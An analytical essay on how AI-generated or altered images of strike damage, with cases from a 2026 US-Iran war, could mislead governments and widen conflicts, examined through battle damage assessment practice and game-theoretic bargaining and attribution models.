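# Synthetic battle damage claims and the risk of unintended escalation between states

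## What battle damage claims are and how a false one could widen a war

A battle damage claim is a statement about what a military strike destroyed, and it often comes with a picture. In early March 2026, days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, the Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper with links to the Iranian state, posted two satellite images that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone strike. According to *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026), a fact check by the German broadcaster DW, the site was a US naval base in Bahrain and the "after" image was faked with AI. Iran had struck that base, though, and genuine satellite images show damage there.

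Militaries misjudged and misreported damage long before AI, but it now takes little effort to make a convincing picture of destruction that never happened. A synthetic damage claim is a claim of strike damage that rests on generated or altered evidence, whether made with AI or by hand. If such a claim appears while two states are already fighting, it could push them into a wider conflict than either wants. That risk depends a good deal on who might believe the claim, which in turn depends on what each party can see for itself after a strike.

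### What a military tries to find out

Battle damage assessment is a military's estimate of what a strike destroyed and what the target can still do. Just Security's *What Counts as a Win?*, an article prompted by the US strikes on three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, divides the work into three questions: what physical damage the strike did, whether the target still functions, and how the loss has affected the enemy's wider system. Analysts use satellite and drone images, intercepted communications, pilots' reports and human sources on the ground, and they often need weeks.

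If an attacker strikes an early-warning radar, a satellite can photograph a hole in the dome, but not whether the electronics underneath still work. Analysts have to listen for transmissions, and silence is ambiguous because the crew may have switched the radar off to hide it. It is even harder to tell whether the enemy can still detect incoming aircraft, because that depends on how many other radars cover the same sky and how soon a replacement arrives, which the attacker may not know.

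Even counts of destroyed equipment can be wrong. In the Kosovo air war of 1999, NATO pilots believed they had destroyed more than 120 Serbian tanks, and their gun-camera footage seemed to support this. According to Just Security, a NATO team on the ground months later could confirm only 93 tanks hit and 26 completely destroyed. Serbian forces had put out decoys and moved equipment at night.

Function is harder to judge because a target can be out of action without being destroyed. Five weeks into the 2026 war, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN that US intelligence considered roughly half of Iran's missile launchers still intact, a total that may have included launchers trapped underground. A buried launcher can't fire, but it may work again once a crew digs it out. A correct assessment of function can therefore be out of date a month later. In May the Oman Observer's *Iran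 retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) reported that, according to newer classified assessments, Iran had regained operational access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz.

The effect on the wider system produced the sharpest dispute of June 2025. Fortune (2025) reported an early finding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back only a few months. The Director of National Intelligence said the sites would take years to rebuild. Both sides of this argument accepted that the bombs had done serious damage. They differed over what the damage meant for a programme whose enriched uranium, by the agency's account, Iran had already moved. (The agency gave its own judgement low confidence, so it was hardly the last word either.)

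A picture of a wrecked radar is evidence only of physical damage, but people who see it tend to assume that the radar no longer works and that the air defences can't detect an attack. A forger can therefore fake the physical damage, which is easier than faking those other effects, and leave viewers to infer the rest.

### Four kinds of false claim

The oldest kind of false damage claim is an honest error. Before the ground campaign against Iraq in 1991, US Central Command relied on pilots' reports and estimated that air strikes had eliminated nearly half of Iraq's elite armoured divisions. CIA analysts who studied satellite images found far less damage, and many of the tanks still worked when the ground war began. Honest errors are dangerous in a way that a stranger's forgery on social media may not be, because the people who make them believe them and are often the same people who decide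 what to bomb next.

Officials can also claim more than the evidence supports. Within hours of the June 2025 strikes, President Trump said they had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, before the intelligence agencies had released any formal assessment. On 8 April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the new campaign had left Iran's military "combat ineffective for years to come", as CBS News reported; the intelligence about the missile sites followed within weeks. Such claims are usually partly true. The same CBS report cites damage assessments showing that the campaign had destroyed much of Iran's conventional navy. Whether an overstated claim is a mistake or a deliberate exaggeration depends on what the official knew at the time, which outsiders can rarely establish.

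Recycled footage is real film of another event. Full Fact's *Video of 2020 market fire in UAE reshared as strike on Israel* (2026) covers a typical case. In the first days of the 2026 war, a commentator posted a video of a burning building and called it the "CIA headquarters in Dubai". *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (Summers, 2026) traced the video to a 2015 residential fire in the neighbouring city of Sharjah. Anyone who finds the original footage can expose this kind of fake, which is one reason to treat it separately from the next kind.

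Generated or altered images may have no original to find. A video that circulated on 17 November 2026 appeared to show damage to the Kerch Strait Bridge, between Russia and Crimea, after a Ukrainian drone attack. Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated 'Sueta' Video Shows Damage To Kerch Strait Bridge* (2026) reports that two online tools detected generative AI in the video, and that one attributed it to Google's software. Forgers also still alter images by hand. Brady Africk, an open-source intelligence researcher, told Chopra (2026), in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, that some fakes are real satellite pictures with signs of damage superimposed.

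Only this last kind counts as a synthetic damage claim, and it is a small part of what forgers can do in wartime. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, lists false orders from commanders among the other military uses of deepfakes, and expects that such tactics will often fail. Fakes can also deny that a strike succeeded. Chopra describes a generated satellite image meant to show that US and Israeli jets had bombed the painted outline of an aircraft while Iran kept its real aircraft elsewhere.

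These kinds of claims mix as they circulate. Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’* (2026) examines a single video that spliced old clips from Lebanon and Gaza with fake material. The distinctions still matter, because the most sophisticated fake may not be the most harmful claim. A fact-checker with a detection tool can debunk an anonymous video in an afternoon, but a minister's exaggeration carries the authority of the state, and the evidence against it may stay classified for years.

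### Who knows what after a strike

After a missile hits its base, a government can send people to count the dead and check whether the radar switches on. The attacker, allies and third states have to infer the damage from a distance, and the public in both countries has even less information. The state that was hit is therefore usually the only one that knows its losses. Theorists of war call this private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other side does not.

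A Washington Post analysis, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026), counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment that Iranian strikes had damaged or destroyed at 15 US military sites by mid-April. This was far more than the US government had publicly acknowledged. The reporters began with 128 satellite images released by Iranian state-affiliated media. They matched 109 of these to independent imagery, set 19 aside because the comparison was inconclusive, and found no manipulation in any.

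That result also indicates that Iran had a fair idea of which buildings it had hit, though it could not tell from the same images how much the damage mattered. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who reviewed the images for the Post, pointed out that US forces sometimes save interceptors by letting through a missile headed for something unimportant, and that commanders may have made emptied sites look occupied. Attackers know least about whether a target still functions and how the damage affects the wider system.

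A government usually knows what damage it has suffered, but it may not in the first hours. It may have lost contact with the base in question, and officers may soften bad news as they report it up the chain of command. A government in that position is briefly as vulnerable to a fake claim as anyone else.

The gap widened for the public during the 2026 war because the main means of checking disappeared. Planet Labs, a US company whose satellites photograph most of the Earth's land every day, began delaying its images of the Gulf on 6 March. According to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), the company extended the delay from four days to fourteen, and on 4 April it began withholding the images indefinitely. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do the same. The open-source investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that this removed independent checking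 in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when people are still arguing about what happened. Gulf governments also detained dozens of people to try to suppress pictures of Iranian drone attacks.

Journalists found ways around the blackout. The Jerusalem Post describes a New York Times investigation that used Iranian releases, video taken on the ground and blurred NASA imagery to identify damage at nine US-linked sites. But this work takes time, and newsrooms make mistakes under pressure. In *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets*, Baig and Kietzmann (2026) admit that AI-generated pictures had fooled several international outlets, including their employer, DW.

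The government that was struck could in principle settle the matter by publishing what it knows, but it has good reasons not to. An accurate list of losses would show the attacker where to aim next, and outsiders will discount a denial because the government would deny the damage whether or not it was real. A forged picture of its own base in ruins is unlikely to fool that government for long, but it can fool almost everyone else, including the citizens it has to answer to. Even an attacker that forges the picture may not know how far it is from the truth.

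### Escalation, wanted and unwanted

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study by the RAND Corporation for the US Air Force, defines escalation as a rise in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a line at least one participant thinks significant. Because these lines depend on what each participant thinks, a military can cross one without noticing. In Bosnia in 1995, NATO planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target simply because the weapon suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders took it for a major escalation. A false damage claim can cause a similar misreading by making a strike on a runway look like a strike on a hospital.

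RAND's researchers distinguish three kinds of escalation. A state may escalate deliberately, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. It may escalate inadvertently, intending the act but misjudging how the other side will respond, as when UN forces drove north through Korea in 1950 and brought China into the war. Or escalation may be accidental, resulting from something nobody meant to do. German bombers hit London by mistake in August 1940, and Britain sent its first raid against Berlin the following night.

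Retaliation for damage that never happened does not fit neatly under any of these, because it is deliberate but based on a mistake. The RAND researchers discuss a similar case, deliberate escalation after a false report of an attack, and say that it resembles accidental escalation in some ways.

The broader term unintended escalation covers such cases. It means that a conflict grows in intensity or in number of parties although the leaders whose steps led to this did not want that result, even if they considered each step carefully. A government that already wants a bigger war and uses a forged photograph as its excuse is escalating on purpose, and the photograph affects its justification more than its conduct.

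According to an analysis from the MIT Center for International Studies, "truly inadvertent wars are rare", since few conflicts in history have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This should lower estimates of the risk that a fake claim starts a war by itself. It is less reassuring once a war is under way, because policymakers can authorise each new strike and still be wrong about what damage the last one did.

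A false damage claim could widen a war in three ways. First, it could mislead leaders. A president who sees persuasive images of a destroyed air-defence network may order a second wave of bombers that they would not have sent after an accurate report. Second, it could create public pressure to retaliate. Citizens who see a forged video of a burning barracks may demand revenge for a raid that their government knows killed nobody. Third, it could make it harder for a state to signal that it wants to stop. If a state fires a deliberately light salvo to end an exchange, but fabricated pictures show the salvo levelling a city block, it may look like the start of a new exchange.

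Each of these can also work against escalation. Commanders use damage assessments to decide whether to strike again, and a commander who wrongly thinks the target is gone will move on. A public that has watched generated footage of an enemy base burning may feel that its side has hit back hard enough. A government looking for a way out can use a face-saving claim, a false or inflated account of a strike, to say it has done enough and stop. A single forged image of a wrecked radar might calm the country that fired the missile but enrage the country that owns the radar, whose government knows the radar still works and has to decide whether to leave the claim unanswered.

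## What bargaining models say about false evidence of damage

An attacker that thinks it has destroyed an enemy radar will probably demand more before it agrees to stop. The government that owns the radar knows it still works and sees no reason to concede more. Whether the two can still agree depends on how far apart their beliefs are and how much they lose by fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) introduced the approach political scientists usually use to work this out.

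### The bargaining range

Fearon begins from the fact that war destroys things both sides value. Both sides would therefore have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement ends the war. An explanation of a war has to show why the governments missed a deal that was better for both, not only that each expected to gain from fighting.

In his example, two states divide $100. Either can choose war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Neither will settle for less than $30, but if each gets at least $31, both are better off than they would be fighting.

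The general version replaces the dollars with shares. Call the prize 1, and let p be the chance that state A wins it in a war against state B. Let cA and cB be the costs of war to each side, as shares of the prize. A expects p − cA from fighting. B expects 1 − p − cB, so B would rather let A have any share below p + cB than fight. Any division that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB is therefore better for both sides than war. These divisions form the bargaining range, which has a width of cA + cB.

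The width of the bargaining range does not depend on p. If A really cripples B's air defences and both sides know it, p goes up and A can expect better terms, but there is as much room for a deal as before. Bargaining can fail when the two sides disagree about p, and false evidence of damage can cause that disagreement.

Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at p, while B puts its own chance at r. A now holds out for at least p − cA and B for at least r − cB. They can agree only if these two demands add up to less than the whole prize:

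(p − cA) + (r − cB) < 1, or p + r < 1 + cA + cB.

The bargaining range closes when p + r exceeds 1 plus the summed costs. In the $100 example, the costs add up to 40% of the prize, so the threshold is 1.4. If both states are certain of victory, each holds out for $80, and $100 cannot cover both demands. If each puts its chances at 60%, each holds out for only $40, which leaves $20 to bargain over. Theorists call this shared overconfidence mutual optimism, and states can still settle despite a fair amount of it if war is expensive.

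Fearon's historical case is the war between Russia and Japan that began in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at 50 percent, provided it attacked at once, so each side's estimate of its own chances added up to well over 100 percent. Japan had made repeated offers over Korea and Manchuria in 1903, but the Tsar's government refused any real compromise because it believed Japan would not dare to attack.

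### Why ignorance alone does not explain war

Fearon argues that a lack of information on Russia's side can't be the whole explanation. Two rational governments with the same facts should arrive at the same estimate, so if their estimates differ, at least one knows something the other does not. Both can see this, and both would gain by sharing what they know, because an agreed estimate would reveal the deals that they prefer to war. A full explanation therefore has to include why they don't share it.

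Fearon's answer is that states have reasons to lie, because a state that convinces its rival that it is strong gets better terms whether or not it is strong. In his small model, A decides how much to grab and B decides whether to fight over it. A does not know how willing B is to fight. B may first announce anything it likes, and the announcement itself does not change either side's payoffs. If A grabbed less after a tough announcement, every B would make one, including a B that had no intention of fighting, so A would learn nothing from it. In equilibrium (leaving aside cases where A picks its demand at random), A demands the same amount whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

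A government can make its announcements more persuasive by taking steps that a bluffer would be reluctant to take, such as mobilising troops or making a public threat that its own citizens would punish it for abandoning. But these steps can raise the risk of war. In 1904, Japan knew from its spies and from a decade of military reform that its army was better than the Russians supposed, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe a mere announcement of this.

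A government whose base has been hit is in much the same position as Japan, because outsiders will discount its denials. It may not even want to deny the damage. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* models a state that wants to look strong in negotiations but would gain from surprise if war came, and finds that a strong state may pretend to be weak. A state with a working radar might therefore not correct a false report that the radar was destroyed, even though the report would lead the attacker to demand more.

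The risk of war also depends on what the two sides are uncertain about. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, derive results that hold for any bargaining procedure, regardless of who makes the offers or in what order. They find that uncertainty about the other side's costs of war is less dangerous, because under some procedures such states never fight. If states are instead uncertain about who would win, and the costs of war are low, every procedure that lets both sides refuse a deal carries some risk of war. Damage claims are mostly about military strength, so they add to this more dangerous kind of uncertainty.

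The theory of mutual optimism is not settled, however. Fey and Ramsay point out that in their own 2007 model, states had private information about their chances of winning, yet no equilibrium led to war. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) accepts Fearon's account but argues that it can't predict particular wars, because uncertainty must also be present in disputes that end peacefully. Otherwise states could tell which disputes were dangerous, and the uncertainty would disappear. A bargaining model can therefore show whether a forged picture widens or narrows the room for agreement, but not that a particular picture will start or prolong a particular war.

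### Learning from offers and from battles

Fearon's model ends when war starts, but forged pictures of strike damage mostly circulate after fighting begins. Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, models states that bargain while they fight. One state proposes a division of the benefits. If the other refuses, they fight a battle over a single military objective, and then the other state makes a proposal. This continues until they agree or one has lost everything. Fighting harms both sides, and they would settle immediately if both knew the odds.

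In Slantchev's model, two states fight because one of them, player 1, does not know how strong its enemy is. The enemy may be weak, moderately strong or very strong, so player 1's chance of winning each battle may be high, middling or low. Player 1 can learn about this from the offers the enemy makes and refuses, and from who wins the battles. The enemy's behavior in negotiations is revealing, but a weak enemy can turn down a fair offer to look strong. Luck plays a large part in any one battle, but Slantchev treats the results as "nonmanipulable". A weak enemy can bluff in negotiations for a while, but it will keep losing battles, and player 1 will work out the truth.

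From this he derives the principle of convergence, which holds that fighting loses its usefulness once the two sides stop learning anything new from it. They settle when they roughly agree on how likely the various outcomes are, and they don't have to agree on who would eventually win. This helps explain why so few wars end in the total defeat of one side.

*The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* claimed that player 1 would learn the enemy's type within three rounds. A weak enemy would accept player 1's first offer, a moderately strong one would reply with an acceptable offer, and a very strong one would make a demand that player 1 was sure to reject. Slantchev withdrew the proof of this claim, Proposition 2, in a 2006 correction. He had assumed that player 1, on receiving an acceptable offer, would still be unsure whether it came from a moderate or a strong enemy. But only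 a moderate enemy would make such an offer, so player 1 should be certain. Once this error is fixed, a patient moderate enemy prefers to copy the strong one and make a demand that player 1 is sure to reject. Player 1 then has to find out which enemy it faces by making tough offers and seeing whether they are refused.

Slantchev maintains that his substantive conclusions still hold in the corrected version, since beliefs still converge and negotiation still reveals more than battle does. That seems fair, but a patient enemy's own proposals reveal less than they did in the original, so player 1 has to rely more on the battles and on how the enemy answers its offers.

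In *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?*, Langlois and Langlois (2011) let the two sides make offers at any moment instead of taking turns. When states take turns, refusing an offer means a fixed period of further losses, which is a reason to accept it. Without that fixed wait, the rivals stop making gradual concessions. They hold to extreme positions and fight on, each hoping the other will give in, until much of the war is over. This result is a good reason not to assume that states settle as soon as they know more. It bears less directly on damage reports, though, because the model leaves out uncertainty about military capabilities, which damage reports would affect.

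Some models fall between these positions. In Ramos-Mercado's *Reasons for Peace*, the two sides wear each other down until a rare piece of battlefield news arrives. Then either one side concedes at once or the attrition resumes on new terms. If real wars work like that, a single report can greatly affect whether a side concedes or the fighting continues.

### When someone can forge the result

Claims about a battle don't change its result, but leaders rarely see that result for themselves, and people can manipulate some of the reports and pictures they rely on. Slantchev mentions sources between the battlefield and the bargaining table, such as intelligence and public opinion, but leaves them for later work.

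Some later models let people falsify information. Sekeris (2025) studies propaganda and the decision to start a conflict, and finds that everyone would be better off without propaganda. In *The Value of Misinformation and Disinformation*, Chang, Keblis and colleagues (2019) ask what a military leader gains when false information passes between two enemies or two allies, and warn that intuition about this can be wrong. Neither paper addresses Slantchev's question of how states learn from battles while they bargain, so any claim about what forged battle reports would do in his model is an inference, though a fairly direct one.

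In one example from the 2006 correction, player 1 starts with a 10% belief that its enemy is very strong rather than moderately strong. Player 1 would win 15% of battles against a very strong enemy and 75% against a moderately strong one. One defeat raises its belief to 27%, and one victory lowers it to 2%. Player 1 keeps testing the enemy with tough offers until its belief passes a threshold, which lies between 30% and 47% for most military positions. It then offers terms that even a very strong enemy will accept, and the war ends.

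Two defeats in a row would carry player 1's belief to 56%, comfortably past the threshold. If forged pictures made the second defeat look like a victory, the belief would drop to 7% instead, and player 1 would go on making offers that a strong enemy refuses. (This counts the battles alone, and in the full model player 1 would also learn from the refusals.)

Forgery could shorten a war by the same logic. Slantchev observes that a run of early victories against a strong opponent slows a state's concessions, while a run of early defeats speeds them up. A state that wrongly believes it is losing will offer better terms sooner, which ends the fighting even though the enemy may not deserve those terms.

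### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how a single picture could close the bargaining range. State A has fired a missile at one of state B's radars. The missile missed, but A does not know this. Before any pictures appear, A thinks there is a 0.2 chance of a hit.

Then a satellite image of a wrecked radar turns up online. Suppose that such an image appears with probability 0.8 after a real hit, and with probability 0.02 when there was no hit. The image is then 40 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, a figure that statisticians call the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, A's belief in a hit rises to

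(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 0.91.

Now suppose that forgery has become easy, so that an image of a wrecked radar appears after 40% of misses instead of 2%. The likelihood ratio falls from 40 to 2. A reader who knows this and sees such an image assigns a probability of 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.32) = 0.33 to a hit. A credulous reader, who still treats pictures as if fakes were rare, assigns 0.91. Economists sometimes model people this way. Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, assume that citizens take manipulated information at face value.

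Suppose A estimates its chance of winning a longer war, p, as 0.5 plus 0.3 times the probability it assigns to having hit the radar. B knows that the missile missed and estimates its own chance, r, at 0.5. If the prize is worth 100 and the war costs each side 6, the bargaining range closes when p + r exceeds 1.12. If the war costs each side 20, the range closes only when p + r exceeds 1.40.

| How A reads the fake | A's belief in a hit | p | p + r | Costs of 6 each | Costs of 20 each |
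|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulously | 0.91 | 0.77 | 1.27 | Range closed | Range open |
| Sceptically | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.10 | Range open | Range open |

With costs of 6, the credulous A demands at least 71 of the 100 and B won't accept less than 44, so no deal is possible. The sceptical A demands only 54, which leaves room for a deal, but only by 2. With costs of 20, a deal is possible in either case because both sides would lose so much by fighting on. On these numbers, one fake picture is most dangerous in a limited conflict in which neither side has yet suffered much, which is also where governments have most to gain from keeping the conflict limited.

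When the costs are 6 each, the range closes as soon as A's belief in a hit passes 0.4. If false images followed only 10% of misses, a careful reader who knew this would correctly arrive at a belief of 0.67 on seeing an image, so a fake would close the range. The careful reader becomes safe only when false images follow more than 30% of misses, because an image is then too weak as evidence to raise the belief above 0.4. Careful readers are therefore most exposed in the period when fakes have become fairly common but images still count as evidence.

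Scepticism also slows learning when the image is genuine. When false images were rare, one picture was enough to raise A's confidence from 0.2 to 0.91. Once they are common, A would have to wait for six independent pictures to become as confident. In Slantchev's account, slower learning means more battles.

Fakes do the most harm when the true picture would calm things down. Suppose A starts with a belief of 0.8 that it hit the radar, and B publishes a genuine photograph of the radar standing undamaged. The same probabilities apply, so a photograph of an intact radar appears 80% of the time if the radar is intact, and 2% or 40% of the time if it is not, depending on whether fakes are rare or common. When fakes are rare, the photograph cuts A's belief in a hit to 0.09. A's estimate of its chances falls to 0.53 and the bargaining range opens. When fakes are common, the same photograph only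 cuts A's belief to 0.67. A still puts its chances at 0.70, the two sides' estimates add up to 1.20, and with costs of 6 the range stays closed. A war that the photograph could have ended continues, even though A was right to discount a photograph from an interested party.

### Which way an error pushes

So far the mistaken party has been an attacker that overrates its own success. This case is straightforward because a state that thinks it is stronger asks for more. Kenkel and Schram (2023) note that in standard models of crisis bargaining, states with stronger private signals are more likely to act in ways that end in war, and also gain more when bargaining ends peacefully. A forged picture can make an attacker this confident even when it lacks the strength to justify it.

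If the target overrates its own losses, the bargaining range widens. A government that has lost contact with its base may briefly believe that the radar is gone. In the worked example, if B believed this with a confidence of 0.91 while A knew that it had missed, B would put its chances at only 0.23. The bargaining range would then be 39 points wide instead of 12. B would accept poor terms, but the two would agree more easily. The exception is a target that expects to lose the rest of its forces soon and decides to use them first. An advantage to striking first shrinks the range again, and B's false belief could then make it rush to attack instead of settling.

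If both sides believe the same fake, the range of deals they would both accept is still 12 points wide, as it would be if both knew the truth, but it shifts in A's favour. A puts its chance of winning at 0.77 and B puts its own at 0.23, so the two estimates add up to 1. B may not honour such a deal after it discovers that its radar was never damaged.

The worst case is two fakes that each make a different side overestimate its chances. Suppose B has also fired at a radar of A's and missed, and a forged picture persuades B that it succeeded. Each side knows that its own radar is intact and believes that the other's is destroyed. Both now put their chances of winning at 0.77, the sum is 1.55, and the bargaining range is closed even when the war costs each side 20. *Optimism and commitment* (Ponsati and Sanchez-Pages, 2010) finds something similar in a model with fully rational states, where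 wars last longest when both sides begin optimistic and events prove both wrong.

Allies complicate this because they can join the war. An ally that thinks its friend's defences have collapsed may join to save it, or may decide that the cause is lost and stay out. Fearon lists the intentions of third states among the things that a government may know more about than its enemy does. A forged picture can make those intentions harder to guess, because neither combatant can be sure whether the ally believed it. The ally's part in the table is an inference from the general logic, and no model cited here includes it.

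| Who is wrong | False belief | Effect on bargaining | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | It did more damage than it did | Demands more than the target will give | Longer war, unless it stops because it thinks the job is done |
| Attacker | It did less damage than it did | Lowers its demands, or strikes again to finish the job | Could go either way |
| Target | It lost more than it did | Accepts worse terms | Earlier settlement, unless it rushes to use what it has left |
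| Target | It lost less than it did | Refuses terms it would otherwise take | Longer war |
| Target's ally | The target is close to collapse | Target may gain or lose support | Wider war if the ally steps in, earlier end if it gives up |
| Attacker's ally | The attacker is winning easily | Attacker may gain a partner and raise its demands | Wider war |

A target's uncertainty about its own losses can also raise the risk of war before it settles on any belief. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that receives a take-it-or-leave-it offer and can first make an effort to find out, in secret, how strong it is. If finding out takes little effort, the state does so. If it takes a great deal, the state never does, and the two sides settle peacefully because neither knows more than the other. War is most likely between these extremes, because the state making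 the offer can't tell whether its opponent has checked, and it may make a tough offer that a well-informed opponent would sometimes accept but an uninformed one rejects. Forged reports of damage presumably make it harder for a government to assess its forces, which in this model could raise or lower the risk of war, depending on how hard it was before.

False evidence of damage can change how much leaders think they would gain by winning a war, as well as who they think will win. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, study two parties that keep raising the pressure until one concedes or a disaster outside their control strikes both. Each party has a private estimate of what it would gain by prevailing. When the parties start out alike, making both estimates more accurate raises the chance that one concedes in time, while raising the stakes lowers it.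 A forged image of a burning hospital could therefore make a timely concession less likely by raising the stakes for leaders, even if everybody agrees that the hospital had no effect on the military balance.

Sorokin and Winter also find that improving only one side's information helps only under certain conditions. If the two parties are already unequal, a small improvement in one side's information can make peace less likely. Correcting one government's mistake about a fake may therefore not always make the situation safer.

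### Would leaders simply ignore the picture?

A rational government knows that pictures are easy to forge and that its enemies, among others, want to mislead it. By Fearon's reasoning about cheap talk, it should ignore a picture from an unknown source, just as it would ignore a boast. If governments behave like this, fakes can't lead them to make demands that close the bargaining range, and at worst will make real pictures useless as evidence.

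This objection is persuasive for crude forgeries, especially when the government can check the damage itself. Leaders do discount claims that a bluffing state could make just as easily. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Fearon recounts that such statements had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". But the Russians meant it, and discounting the warning helped Germany blunder into a war with them.

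Even among rational states, statements that are as easy to make when false as when true can sometimes carry information. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) gives a threatened state options besides fighting or backing down, such as building up its arms or looking for new allies. With those options available, such statements by an adversary can change what the state believes about the adversary's intentions. A forged picture also differs somewhat from an announcement. If B's leaders declare that their missile destroyed A's base, A can discount the declaration because B has an obvious motive for making it. If the same claim arrives as a satellite image on an anonymous account, an analyst may treat it as battlefield evidence, which nobody can fake in Slantchev's model.

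Real governments are not perfectly rational either. Fearon finds it entirely plausible that analysts with the same facts would reach different conclusions because the problem is too complicated for them, but his 1995 article sets this possibility aside to ask why fully rational states would fight. His later paper, *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, describes an explanation of long wars in which both sides overrate their chances for this sort of reason until fighting corrects their expectations. A forged success gives leaders already inclined to optimism another reason to hold out, and fighting corrects them more slowly if they misread its results.

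Discounting the images also requires knowing how often false ones follow a miss. The sceptic in the worked example knows the figure is 40%. In the hours after a real strike nobody knows it, and a leader has to guess from earlier conflicts. A leader whose experience comes from a time when convincing fakes were rare may guess 2%, apply Bayes' rule correctly and arrive at 0.91. Waiting for better evidence would help, but commanders may have to decide on the next strike first, and a satellite blackout like the one in 2026 would lengthen the wait.

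Sources that copy one another can mislead even the sceptical A. Suppose A sees the forged image on social media, and an hour later receives a report from a friendly intelligence service that relies on the same image without mentioning it. The report adds no new evidence. But if A treats it as independent and discounts it as carefully as the first, A's belief rises from 0.33 to 0.50, past the 0.4 at which the bargaining range closes when war costs each side 6. After six such reports, A's belief would be 0.94, higher than that of the credulous reader who saw the image once.

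## Models of false alarms and of third parties who provoke

A forged picture can mislead a government about the amount of damage, but it can also suggest an attack that never happened or blame a real one on the wrong state. Its maker may want two other states to fight. Models of the bargaining range mostly leave out these possibilities, but some models of deterrence and provocation address them directly.

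### Three mistakes about an attack

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, study a government that can't be sure who attacked it, or whether anyone did. They had cyberattacks in mind, but the model is general. One of several potential attackers may get a chance to strike. The defender then sees a signal, which stands for everything it knows about the event, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. It gains from hitting the guilty party and loses from hitting an innocent one.

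A false alarm is a signal of an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to get into its voter database, but the party's Michigan branch had hired the hackers to run a test. A defender can also miss a real attack. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges for more than a year while Iran blamed faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage by insiders. Or a defender may misidentify the attacker. In 1998 the United States traced intrusions into its military networks to Abu Dhabi, suspected Iraq and sent a strike team, but three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel were responsible.

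Forgers can cause all of these mistakes. A picture of a strike that never happened is a false alarm. When fakes are common, people may dismiss genuine pictures, and real attacks may go unanswered. False markings on the debris in a picture can lead people to blame the wrong state.

The defender works out whom to blame with Bayes' rule. Let a₁ be the probability that attacker 1 strikes and π₁ the probability of the signal if it does, with a₂ and π₂ the same for attacker 2. Let π₀ be the probability of the signal if nobody strikes. With two potential attackers, the belief that attacker 1 is guilty is

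a₁π₁ / (a₁π₁ + a₂π₂ + (1 − a₁ − a₂)π₀)

The defender retaliates if this belief is high enough to justify the risk of hitting an innocent state.

The formula shows why one attacker's aggression makes the others bolder. Suppose a state has two hostile neighbours, each with a 10% chance of striking it. The same alarm goes off after 80% of strikes by either neighbour, and 2% of the time when neither strikes. When it goes off, the state is 45% sure that the second neighbour struck. If the first neighbour's chance of striking rises to 30%, that figure falls to 24%. The second neighbour then runs less risk of retaliation, so it has more reason to strike.

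Baliga and colleagues find that, other things being equal, attackers are more likely to imitate states that attack often or whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because the defender is quick to blame those states. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. Someone forging evidence of a strike that never happened would presumably also blame a state with a record of such strikes.

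### When better information weakens deterrence

In this model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, because the defender trusts each alarm more and an attack adds more to the attacker's risk of punishment. Other improvements can weaken deterrence.

In one of the paper's examples, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it fails to detect a third of each country's attacks. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, but no Israeli attack looks Saudi. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Iran can no longer be sure who is behind attacks that look Saudi, so it stops retaliating for them, and Saudi Arabia starts attacking at every opportunity. Because some of those attacks look Israeli,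 Iran also becomes too unsure to retaliate for attacks that look Israeli. It ends up never retaliating, and both countries attack whenever they can.

Greater certainty about who attacked can also lead to more attacks. In another example, North Korea attacks 25% of the time. The United States sees traces of North Korean servers after three-quarters of those attacks, but also on a quarter of occasions when there was no attack. American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, which they can find after a quarter of attacks. When they see the server traces without the code, they have more reason to suspect a false alarm. The United States therefore retaliates less often, and North Korea's rate of attack rises to 33%.

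Something similar could happen with strike images. If more genuine photographs carried provenance data (a record of where an image came from and how it was changed), analysts would have more reason to doubt genuine photographs that lacked it. An attacker might then get away with strikes recorded only on phones that don't add this data.

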